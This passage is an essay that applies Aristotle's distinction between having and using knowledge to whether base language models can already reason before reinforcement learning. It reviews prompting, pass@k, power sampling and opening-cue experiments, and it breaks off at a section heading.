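# First and second actuality in base models and stored weights

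## What Aristotle distinguished, and what a base model is

Aristotle distinguished having knowledge (first actuality) from using it (second actuality). A sleeping geometer still knows geometry, although she isn't proving anything. A child who has never studied geometry doesn't know it yet, but she could learn it.

The distinction bears on a disagreement about large language models, the computer programs that write text and, lately, solve hard mathematical problems. Developers first train such a program to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and to reason at length. On one view, the base model can already reason, much as the sleeping geometer already knows geometry, and the later training only brings the ability out. On another view, the later training creates the ability. A third view is that no machine possesses knowledge in Aristotle's sense,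 so the comparison with a geometer does not fit.

Aristotle's example of the sleeper comes from *On the Generation of Animals*, a treatise on how animals reproduce. He asks there whether semen has soul, which for him means whatever makes a living body alive. He answers that it has soul potentially, and adds that a potential thing can be nearer to its realisation or further from it. A sleeping mathematician is further from doing mathematics than one who is awake, and one who is awake but idle is further from it than one at work. *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics* (de Haas, 2018) quotes a version that has a "sleeping geometer" instead. The people in this passage all know mathematics and differ only in how close they are to using it. Aristotle draws the distinction between the geometer and the child in another work.

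### Three ways of being a knower

In *On the Soul* II 5, Aristotle distinguishes three senses of "a knower", using grammar as his example. Burnyeat's *De Anima II 5* (2002), a close study of that chapter, takes "grammar" to mean simply the ability to read and write, as it ordinarily did in Aristotle's day.

Any human being is a knower in the weakest sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can come to know things. Someone who has learned to read is a knower in a stronger sense, because she can use her knowledge when she wishes, so long as nothing outside prevents her. Someone who is now recognising or writing a particular letter A knows in the full sense. Later philosophers gave these stages the following names.

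| The person | As a potentiality | As an actuality |
|---|---|---|
| A human who could learn to read | first potentiality | none |
| Someone who can read but is not reading | second potentiality | first actuality |
| Someone reading this letter A | none | second actuality |

The middle row has two labels because we can compare the literate person with the person in either neighbouring row. Her ability to read is an actuality when we compare her with someone who never learned, and a potentiality when we compare her with someone who is reading. Aristotle makes the first comparison earlier in the same work to define the soul. He reasons that a sleeping animal is still alive, just as a person who is not using her knowledge still has it.

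The numbering is tidier than Aristotle's own account. Burnyeat points out that only one of the four labels, "first actuality", is Aristotle's. De Haas thinks Aristotle may have had reasons to avoid the others, since a process might have more steps than the scheme allows, and it is unclear whether one should then add a third and fourth potentiality. That worry may also apply to machines whose training now has many stages.

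De Haas also finds, in Aristotle's early work the *Protrepticus*, the claim that the verb "know" belongs more to the person using knowledge than to the person who merely has it. "More" here means prior, as health is prior to the wholesome food that produces it, rather than greater in amount. So the stages differ in kind, which fits a little awkwardly with the idea that the sleeping geometer is some distance from her realisation. The two ideas are compatible because waking brings her closer to a proof without adding to her knowledge of geometry. Distance from use therefore varies within the middle stage and is a poor measure of whether someone is in that stage at all. A person who has the knowledge might need a great deal of rousing to use it, while a person who lacks it might need only one short lesson.

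Aristotle's last example in the chapter makes the same point using politics. We can say of both a boy and a grown man that he may become a general. Burnyeat suggests that the example depends on the legal age for the office, which at Athens was probably at least thirty. The boy has to grow up before he can be elected, while the man only has to win an election.

### Learning and exercise

The stages differ in the kind of change that leads from one to the next. A pupil learns to read under instruction from someone who already can, by passing many times from ignorance of a letter to knowledge of it. The knowledge replaces the ignorance, roughly as warmth replaces cold. Aristotle calls this type of change a kind of destruction of one contrary by another.

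A literate person doesn't lose her knowledge by reading a book; if anything, reading helps her keep it. Aristotle concludes that the passage from having knowledge to using it is either not an alteration, being "a development into its true self or actuality", or an alteration in a quite different sense. Thinking doesn't turn a wise man into a different sort of man, just as building doesn't change what sort of man a builder is.

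Aristotle adds that whatever leads a person from having knowledge to using it should not be called teaching and should have another name, which he does not supply. Machine-learning researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability that they suppose it already has. Much of the disagreement over base models is about which procedures count as elicitation and which count as teaching.

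A person can have knowledge while being unable to use it, and waking is the plainest example. De Haas cites a passage of Aristotle's *Physics* about people who recover from sleep, drunkenness or disease. Nobody says that such a person has acquired her knowledge again, even though she could not have used it a moment earlier.

Scholars disagree about the first of these changes, learning, because Aristotle seems to describe it in two ways. He first treats it as the destruction of ignorance, but a few lines later he says that learning too is either not a case of being acted upon, or a special kind of alteration, towards a thing's settled states and its nature. On Burnyeat's reading, these are two descriptions of one process. If we describe the pupil as ignorant, learning is an ordinary alteration that replaces one quality with its opposite. But she is also a human being who could know all along,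 and under that description learning destroys nothing and develops a nature that she had before and keeps afterwards. Burnyeat remarks that she must keep it, because the capacity to learn is part of being human, and she would cease to exist if learning used it up.

According to Bowin's *Aristotle on Various Types of Alteration in De Anima II 5* (2011), Robert Heinaman thinks Aristotle is drawing two separate distinctions. The first is between learning, which is an ordinary alteration, and exercising knowledge, which is a switch out of inactivity. The second is between changes that destroy something and changes that preserve it.

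Bowin denies that learning, properly described, is an ordinary alteration. In a later paper, *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5* (2012), he objects to Burnyeat that if the two ends of the process are not opposed, then on Aristotle's own principles there is no change. To solve this, he distinguishes two sorts of ignorance. False belief is the contrary of knowledge, while having no view is a lack of knowledge but not its contrary, just as a thing that is neither good nor bad is not the contrary of a good one. A pupil who starts with no view and has a competent teacher can therefore gain knowledge without any contrary being destroyed. Bowin takes the many changes out of a contrary state to be a wavering between true and false opinion during learning. *Aristotle on Learning in De Anima II.5* (2010), his earlier paper, describes knowledge as the point at which the wavering settles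 down.

The question about language models does not depend on which of the three readings is right. On all three, the learner ends with a settled state that she lacked at the start, while someone who merely begins to use what she has does not. Bowin's account adds that a learner partway along will sometimes be right. Burnyeat makes a similar point about apprentices, who learn to build by building, though not yet with the master's finished skill. Because learners can perform correctly before they possess the knowledge or skill, a single correct performance cannot show which stage a person has reached.

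### Four marks of possession

Aristotle's texts yield four marks that distinguish someone who has knowledge from someone who could only get it, though he does not present them as a checklist. A language model may have some of these marks and not others.

Knowledge, such as geometry, has to be learned, but Aristotle says an animal has sight from birth because its parent brought about the first change before then. A newborn animal has the ability to see in the same way that a literate person has the ability to read, and it only has to open its eyes to use it.

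The knower also works from knowledge of her own. Perception needs an external object to set it off, whereas the objects of knowledge are universals, which Aristotle says are in a sense within the soul. The geometer does not need someone beside her supplying the steps. However, Aristotle extends the point about perception to knowledge that deals with perceptible things, and reading is presumably such a case, since a reader needs a page. So someone who needs material to work on can still possess the knowledge, but needing somebody else's reasoning counts against possession.

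A literate person can also exercise her knowledge at will, reading when she wishes if nothing hinders her. De Haas collects from Aristotle's ethics a list of possible hindrances, including sleep, madness, drunkenness and strong desire. What the wish amounts to, and whether anything in a machine could take its place, is a large separate question. The chapter of *On the Generation of Animals* with the sleeping mathematician in it also mentions automatic devices that people exhibited as curiosities. Aristotle writes that their parts at rest have "a sort of potentiality of motion" and that they move when something external has set the first part going, but he doesn't mention a wish.

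Finally, knowledge lasts. Aristotle calls it a *hexis*, a settled state that a person gains by learning or practice, and in the *Categories* he contrasts it with passing conditions. A literate person does not lose her literacy in the ordinary course of things, as a warm stone loses its heat, though Burnyeat allows that she can lose what she knew through disuse, forgetting or illness. He adds that if knowledge is mastery of a whole subject, it begins when the mistakes stop, and one can tell only afterwards which mistake was the last. Reliability over time is therefore part of the evidence that someone has knowledge, and a short run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks.

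### How a base model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The output depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions.

Training adjusts them. A computer runs the model over a stretch of real text and, at every position, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact comes next. The measure of error, or loss, is

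L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is small when the true continuations got high probabilities. The computer then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and goes on to the next batch of text. Nobody writes a rule of arithmetic or logic into the model at any point. But text contains sums and proofs, and a model that could carry out the sum would predict the digits after the equals sign better than one that could not. That is why training on prediction might produce an ability to reason. Whether it does is the matter in dispute.

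This long first phase is called pre-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models whose largest has 375 billion weights, describes a current example. The pre-training data were web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, cut into sequences of about 8,000 tokens. About ten trillion of the tokens were synthetic. Each later stage started from the previous stage's checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights. According to the report, pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge and its general language ability, and post-training, the last group of stages, "sharpens" it on selected domains. The word "sharpens" fits the example of the sleeping geometer, but the report is describing the developers' plan, and no experiment supports the description.

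Between pre-training and post-training there is now usually another phase, called mid-training. The name reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025), and it still lacks a standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the other two, typically one that mixes some general text with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. Mid-training is shorter than pre-training and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data in this phase shift from general web text towards a better selection, richer in code, science and worked reasoning. The size of each adjustment to the weights also falls quickly to almost nothing, which can help consolidate what the model has learned.

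*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding and reasoning among the abilities that developers use mid-training to strengthen. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the model's developers took their mid-training data from public collections that others had prepared for post-training and structured reasoning. They formatted every sample as a conversation and separated the intermediate steps from the final answer. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the company Zyphra included long worked reasoning in every phase of pre-training and mid-training. This material made up most of the mix in the mid-training phases, one of which ran to 1.2 trillion tokens. Zyphra cites earlier research in which adding such material early produced gains that later fine-tuning did not reproduce.

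So a base model of 2026 may have been trained on an enormous number of step-by-step solutions before anyone begins to train it to reason. If it then reasons well with little help, that is evidence that this base model already had the ability, but not that predicting ordinary text is enough to produce it. Older base models were trained on less of this material, so results from one kind should not be applied to the other without argument.

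### Weights, running and further training

When a training phase ends, the model's weights are stored in a file. A model with eight billion weights, at the common rate of two bytes for each, fills about sixteen gigabytes of disk. The file does nothing by itself. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory, takes in some text, calculates the probabilities for the next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A long chain of reasoning takes thousands of these steps. Running the model doesn't change its weights, so unless someone trains it again, a model that has just solved a thousand problems has exactly the weights it had before the first. In this respect it differs from Aristotle's reader, whose knowledge gets stronger with use.

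There are broadly two ways to change a model's behaviour, and the difference between them matters a lot here. One is prompting, which changes the input text and leaves the weights alone. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a bare exam question with another exam question, as a real exam paper would. If the prompt includes two or three solved problems first, or starts the answer with a few fixed words that usually introduce a solution, the likely continuation becomes a solution. If that works, the ability was in some sense already in the weights, although it is unclear how much of it came from the prompt.

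Post-training changes the weights by two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers from people or from another model and trains the model to predict them by the same procedure as before. This looks much like Aristotle's instruction by someone who already knows. In reinforcement learning (RL), in the form that matters here, the model makes several attempts at a problem with no example to copy. A program checks each final answer, and the training makes the attempts that passed more probable and the ones that failed less probable. In a common version, the update from attempt i is scaled by rᵢ − r̄, where rᵢ is the attempt's reward (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) and r̄ is the average reward in the group.

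Under the formula, when every attempt in the group fails, every push is zero, and that problem contributes nothing to that round of training. Both sides of the argument use this fact. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and gets eight tries, at least one will succeed about 34% of the time, giving training something to reinforce. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, the figure drops below 0.1%. Reinforcement learning can only start from solutions that the model already produces occasionally, which makes it look like waking the geometer. But the geometer can wake without thousands of corrections, whereas reinforcement learning proceeds by a long series of them and may make solutions common that were extremely rare at the start.

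### Counting attempts

Researchers who want to know what a base model can do therefore give it many tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 5%, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of including at least one success, and sixty-four have about a 96% chance. To estimate this chance for k attempts, researchers draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random choice of k from the n would contain at least one correct attempt. That probability is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average it over the problems.

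The choice of k can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while a second always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, they score 5% and 60%. With sixty-four, they score 96% and 60%. The first model can solve a wider range of problems, but being right once in twenty tries may not amount to having the knowledge in Aristotle's sense of a settled state. It may be closer to the wavering of Bowin's learner, who has not yet come to rest. A high score at large k can also come from guessing, since a student who guesses blindly among four options will hit the right one within sixteen tries about 99% of the time.

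Aristotle's scheme applies to one piece of knowledge at a time. A girl who can read but knows no geometry is in the middle stage for letters and the first stage for proofs. A base model has clearly acquired something that a set of random weights lacks, but its fluency in English does not settle which stage it is in for reasoning. For a particular base model with a particular training history, the question is whether post-training gives it the ability to reason, as learning does for the child, or lets it use an ability it already has, as waking does for a sleeping geometer.

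## The view that base models already have reasoning ability

If a base model is like the sleeping geometer, researchers should be able to get good reasoning out of it without further training. The best evidence for this view therefore comes from experiments that leave the weights unchanged and vary only the prompt, the number of attempts, or the method for picking tokens.

### Early prompting results

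In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting. Earlier prompts often included a few example problems with their answers before the question. Wei's group added the working to each example, and the model then wrote out its own working too. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that with this method PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

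Worked examples might teach a model a method as well as draw out one it already has. Kojima and colleagues removed the examples and started the answer with "Let's think step by step". The model continued from there, and they used a second prompt, ending in words such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get the final answer. PaLM's score rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. The gains for text-davinci-002 are better known. It rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith and nearly quadrupled its GSM8K score, to 40.7%. But OpenAI had already trained that model to follow instructions, so PaLM's figures are better evidence about base models.

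The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the competence in the answers must have come from the model. Small models gained little or nothing from it, as one would expect if they lacked that competence. The gain also depended on the wording. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 77.3% when its answer began with just "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think". With "Abrakadabra!" it scored 15.5%, slightly worse than with no added words. Kojima and colleagues concluded that the words help when they encourage reasoning. That was a natural conclusion in 2022, but later experiments with edited training data have made it look doubtful.

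### Many attempts at the same problem

RL-trained models clearly beat their base models when each gets one attempt per problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this lead remains when both get many attempts. They gave models from before and after RL the same prompts, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 answers to each problem. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested programming and problems with pictures, but most of the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training, so the mathematics results are the most direct evidence about base models.

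The RL models led when k was small. As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva problems, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a long RL run on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition math. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 somewhat easier ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

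| RL steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RL nearly tripled the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH, while the share of problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by five points. On MATH-500, however, the model's score at 256 attempts was a point higher after 150 steps of RL than before. The view can still be right if RL adds few problems that the base model couldn't solve, and the lists of solved problems support this. Of the thirty problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about fifty consecutive programming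 problems, the RL model solved twenty, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K questions that it answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had both sound reasoning and the right answer.

Their last test asked whether the RL model's solutions would surprise the base model. It used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens to a problem x is

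exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The base model's perplexity on the RL model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the RL model was writing the kind of answer to which the base model already assigned the highest probability.

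This is the weakest part of the case. The test covered only two AIME problems, with sixteen answers per problem from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so a solution can have low perplexity under the base model and still depend on a step that the base model would almost never take. If a thousand-token solution contains a single token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

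Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes good solutions more frequent but does not supply new ones, so the reasoning of current RL-trained models is bounded by that of their base models. Their explanation is that the number of possible texts is enormous, and most departures from what is already probable under the model are nonsense and earn no reward. They allow that better exploration, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, might overcome this limit.

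Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. This makes the other comparisons more convincing, because it shows that pass@k can detect when a model becomes able to solve a wider range of problems. The result also fits Aristotle's distinction, since learning from a teacher's solutions gave the model new abilities, while rewarding a model for its own attempts mostly made it use existing abilities more often.

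But a person who proves a theorem once in 256 tries is not much like a geometer. To answer this objection, a defender of the view has to show a base model reasoning well on a single attempt, without further training.

### Favouring the model's own likelier answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, came close to RL's single-attempt scores without training, example solutions or an answer checker, by changing how tokens are picked. The probability a model gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Their method, power sampling, raises that product to a power α and draws answers in proportion to the result. With α = 4, the value they found best, an answer twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

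Low-temperature sampling, an older method, sharpens the choice of each token separately, so it can favour a different step from power sampling. Suppose α = 2, and one first step leads to a single continuation with probability 0.40, while another leads to three continuations with probability 0.20 each. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of each step's continuations before raising the total to the power α. This gives 0.40² = 0.16 for the first step and 0.60² = 0.36 for the second, so it favours the second. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to the power α before adding. This gives 0.16 and 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so it favours the first step, which leads to the single most probable answer. The difference matters in mathematics, where a step can look reasonable but leave no good way to continue.

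No computer can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a stretch of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps one of the two versions, using a rule that favours the more probable one. After about ten revisions, it moves on to the next stretch.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after RL. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the corresponding scores were 32.9%, 57.3% and 53.7%. The RL model had trained only on mathematics, so the programming comparison is slightly biased toward power sampling. One of the three models in the study, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was not a base model, and RL barely improved its mathematics, so the fact that power sampling beat RL on that model means less.

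Low-temperature sampling alone, without the new method, produced most of the improvement, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.0% on MATH-500. Ordinary sampling sometimes picks an improbable token, and in a solution hundreds of tokens long, one bad pick can make the answer wrong. Part of a base model's apparent inability to reason therefore comes from randomness that sampling adds when the model is run.

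Base models' scores also depend heavily on how researchers pose the questions. Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH-500, while Karan and Du measured it at 49.8%. After RL, it scored about 74% in both studies, so RL appeared to add about 40 points in the first and 24 in the second.

Power sampling answers part of the objection about luck. The sampler uses only the model's own probabilities and has no information about which answers are right. If favouring probable answers raises accuracy this much, the base model must tend to give correct solutions higher probabilities than wrong ones, which a blind guesser would not do. The method used nearly nine times as many tokens per answer, though *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) offers an approximation that needs less computation. An outside program still has to do the revising, which makes the base model an odd case of having an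 ability, like a geometer who could prove theorems only when somebody kept making her rewrite the second half.

### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, matched RL on several tests with a much smaller intervention. They fixed the first two tokens of the answer and let the base model write the rest in the ordinary way. Their reasoning starts from an identity in probability:

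p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

Here x is the problem, c is the opening of the answer and y is the rest. The first factor on the right is the probability that the model opens with c, and the second is the probability that it then continues with y. A base model could do badly on a test because its continuations are poor whatever the opening, in which case it lacks the ability, or because it seldom produces an opening that it would follow with good reasoning. Ordinary test scores combine these two effects, and fixing c separates them.

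One of their examples shows how much an opening can matter. Two-thirds of a school's students take music, 834 students take music, and the question is how many students there are. When the answer began with the word "Answer", Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 1002 and stopped. When it began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", the model worked through the fractions for 335 tokens and got 1251, which is right. (The full stop is there because the prompt ends without one, and a base model tends to finish the sentence.)

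Wang and colleagues found this opening cue without looking at any correct answers. They first collected the twenty openings, of one or two tokens, that the model was most likely to produce on a hundred training problems. They then fixed each opening in turn, drew sixteen continuations for each of thirty problems and measured how far the final answers agreed. The measure was Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

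where p(a) is the share of continuations that ended in answer a. If all sixteen agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is 1. They kept the opening with the lowest average. For Olmo-3-7B it was 0.44, against 1.46 with no cue.

Agreement was a good guide here, though it does not guarantee truth, since a model can make the same mistake sixteen times. When they later tried 500 openings and checked the answers, the best beat the chosen one by only 1.1 points. The cue also did better than "Let's analyze the problem carefully", a sentence that another program had found using correct answers and that took Olmo-3-7B to 67% on MATH-500.

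The table compares Olmo-3-7B with a version its developers trained by RL directly from the base model. All figures are percentages of problems solved on a single attempt.

| Test | Base model | Base model with opening cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |

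A different cue, "Alright" followed by a comma, raised the Qwen3-14B base model's score on MATH-500 from 72% to 87%, the same score it reached after RL. The cue is the same for every problem and contains no step of any solution. So anyone who says the RL model can reason about problems of this difficulty has little reason to deny that the base model can too.

However, the cue does not recover all of RL's gains. The RL version of Olmo-3-7B stayed ahead on the two hardest tests in the table. On AIME 2024, even with sixteen attempts per problem, the RL model solved 69% of the problems and the cued base model 57%. That test has only thirty problems, and the base models in the experiments of Yue and colleagues often needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up. Still, a defender of RL should look here for evidence that it adds something new.

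Wang and colleagues found no useful cue for Llama-3.1-8B, which usually failed to give any recognisable answer to their main prompt. With four worked examples, it scored about 19% on MATH-500, and adding a cue then lowered its score. Llama-3.1-8B seems to lack whatever Olmo-3-7B has, or to have it in a form that nobody has yet elicited.

### What RL changed

If the base model already had the ability, we still need to explain what RL changed. Wang and colleagues compared the base and RL models token by token, giving both the same preceding text. The models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that. RL had raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo-3-7B, and of the "Alright" opening from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B.

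In the next experiment, one model began each answer and the other took over two tokens after the first blank line. When the RL version of Olmo-3-7B wrote the opening and the base model wrote the rest, the pair scored 77.7% on MATH-500, slightly above the RL model on its own. When the base model wrote the opening and the RL model continued, the score was 43.7%, barely better than the base model alone. This is a very direct test, but the second result needs some care, because the RL model can do little if the base model has already written down a wrong answer.

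The RL model's advantage also depended on the wording of the prompt. The RL version of Olmo-3-7B fell from 75% to 53% on MATH-500 when the prompt was unlike the one used in its training, and fixing the cue brought it back to 77.5%. A larger RL model made from Olmo-3-32B fell from 90% to 54% and recovered to 92%. Much of what RL taught these models seems to have been how to start their answers well when given one particular prompt.

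Longer answers alone do not seem to explain why "Okay" helps. Cued answers averaged 6,700 tokens, against 4,800 for uncued ones, but some other openings produced answers twice as long as the cued ones and scored lower than using no cue. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same length and marked what had been written by then, the cued answers were better at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote among nine uncued answers, using 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one cued answer.

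The results from repeated attempts agree well with this. Without any cue, Olmo-3-7B solved 94% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in sixteen tries. The cue raised that only to 95%, but it nearly doubled how often the model solved the problems. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du with the same main title, similarly concludes from earlier work that RL concentrates a model on reasoning that was already probable.

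### Making "chicken" work

Why should "Okay" make a model reason? Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data contained many long worked solutions written by other models, and "Okay" opened 83% of them. To find out whether that association caused the effect, Wang and colleagues went back to the model as it stood at the end of pre-training and repeated part of the mid-training on edited text. (This does change weights, but the purpose was to explain the cue rather than to improve the model.)

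In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout ten billion tokens. Before the edit, a model whose answer began with "Chicken" scored 2.4% on MATH-500. When asked to factor an algebraic expression, it produced a problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit it scored 37.2%, and given the same expression it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor" and factored it correctly. Answers beginning with "Okay" scored 38.3% in the same model. In ordinary sentences the model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food. When they repeated the edit over the full mid-training of a hundred billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, as good as "Okay" in the released model.

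"Okay" had kept its effect even though the edited data no longer contained it, probably because it already helped a little before mid-training. So Wang and colleagues also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a large set of short questions and answers. The retrained model responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2%, while with "Chicken" it still scored 40.1%. The same pattern appeared in a second model, SmolLM3-3B.

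Editing the training text also changed which instructions worked. After an edit that replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the prompt "Think duck duck goose" raised Olmo-3-7B to 16.5% on MATH-500, against 14.9% for "Think step by step". "Abrakadabra!" may have failed as a prompt in 2022 only because too few solutions in the training text began with it. At the time, it seemed that a phrase had to describe reasoning to work.

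These results could mean that the model has an ability to reason and that the trigger for it is arbitrary, just as an alarm clock can wake a geometer although its ringing has nothing to do with geometry. They could also mean that the model has a conditioned response, and Wang and colleagues compare the cue to the bell that made Pavlov's dogs salivate. On this reading, the model produces a certain kind of text after certain words because that kind of text followed them in training. It would produce questions or nonsense just as readily if training had paired the words with those instead.

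The second reading explains the trigger very well, but it explains the solutions less well. Salivation is the same response every time, whereas the model has to work out a different answer for each problem, and most of the MATH-500 answers that followed the cue were right. The edit that stopped "Okay" from working as a trigger also left the reasoning intact after "Chicken", "Hmm" and "Alright", so the model can lose one trigger without losing the ability. "Hmm" is especially hard to explain by simple conditioning. It opened only 13 of nearly 149,000 worked solutions, yet before any edit it worked about as well as "Okay", which opened more than 80% of them. Its effect did not come from opening solutions, though it may have come from the word's use in the middle of solutions or in ordinary text.

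Even so, the conditioned-response reading explains why a cue can select the wrong kind of text. The comparison with the geometer leaves this out, because waking her doesn't determine whether she does geometry or something else. When the answer began with the word "Problem", Olmo-3-7B often restated the task and listed sensible steps without carrying out the calculation, and it scored 6.3%. The cue's position also mattered, which the comparison with waking doesn't explain well. "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70%, but at the start of any of the next four it gave 30% or less, which was worse than no cue.

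The two readings are compatible up to a point. Pavlov's dogs could already salivate before they ever heard the bell, and conditioning attached a new trigger to that ability. If the model's case is similar, the data edits show that the trigger is learned and arbitrary, which is consistent with the model already having the reasoning ability as a first actuality. But they cast doubt on the idea that the model can use this ability at will, since here a researcher supplied the opening.

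### What these base models had already read

The obvious objection is that Olmo-3-7B, though a base model, had been trained on the output of reasoning models. Its mid-training included worked solutions from QwQ, Gemini and other models that their developers had already trained to reason at length.

The evidence suggests that mid-training mattered a great deal. With the "Okay" cue, the score on MATH-500 was 31.9% after ten billion tokens of mid-training and 75.4% after a hundred billion, with the same prompt and length limit. Part of that difference may come from the training schedule, since the shorter run stopped while the weight updates were still large. But SmolLM3-3B showed a similar pattern. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of worked solutions in its last training stage from 0.55% to 10%, the score with "Okay" rose from 19% to 25%, and scores with the other openings they tried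 rose too. If the solutions had only linked a cue to an ability the model already had, we would not expect scores to rise with every opening tried.

A defender of the view can accept all of this. The claim is that base models have the ability before RL begins, whether they got it from web pages or from another model's solutions. A geometer also has to learn geometry at some point. In Aristotle's terms, mid-training would take the model from first potentiality to first actuality, and a cue or a round of RL would then lead it to exercise the ability.

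The concession limits what Olmo-3-7B can show about models trained on plain text. The cue already helped both the 7-billion and the 32-billion-weight models at the end of pre-training, so mid-training did not create the whole effect. At that stage, however, the 7-billion-weight model's most probable continuation of "Okay" was "so I'm not sure", and it became "let's see" only after mid-training. For older models, the best evidence is still PaLM's 43% on school word problems with "Let's think step by step". That is a real but modest ability, and Kojima and colleagues point out that even then the public knew little about what was in the training data.

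The evidence is also limited because nearly all of it comes from mathematics and programming. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov et al., 2026) tested elicitation on a wider range of tasks from cognitive psychology. It used a system of prompts in which a model directs its own reasoning step by step, and compared the results with the same model's trained "thinking" mode. With a large enough model, the prompts matched or beat that mode on arithmetic, programming and reasoning about probabilities, but fell short on tasks that involve taking risks or choosing between options whose payoffs keep changing. All the models had been post-trained, so the result does not transfer directly to base models. Still, a base model that already has mathematics in the way a geometer does may have other kinds of reasoning only in the way a child does.

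## The view that later training gives abilities the base model lacked

School mathematics is a poor test for new abilities, because people outside the company that trained a model seldom know which solutions were in its training data. If the model solves more problems after RL, it may have learned something new, or it may be making more frequent use of what it had already learned. Researchers who think that later training creates abilities therefore work mostly with invented tasks, where they know what the model had learned before that training.

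Part of this view is uncontroversial. Yue and colleagues doubt that RL adds new reasoning, but they found that training on a stronger model's worked solutions does add some. The dispute is about RL, where the model has no solutions to copy.

### Withholding the combination

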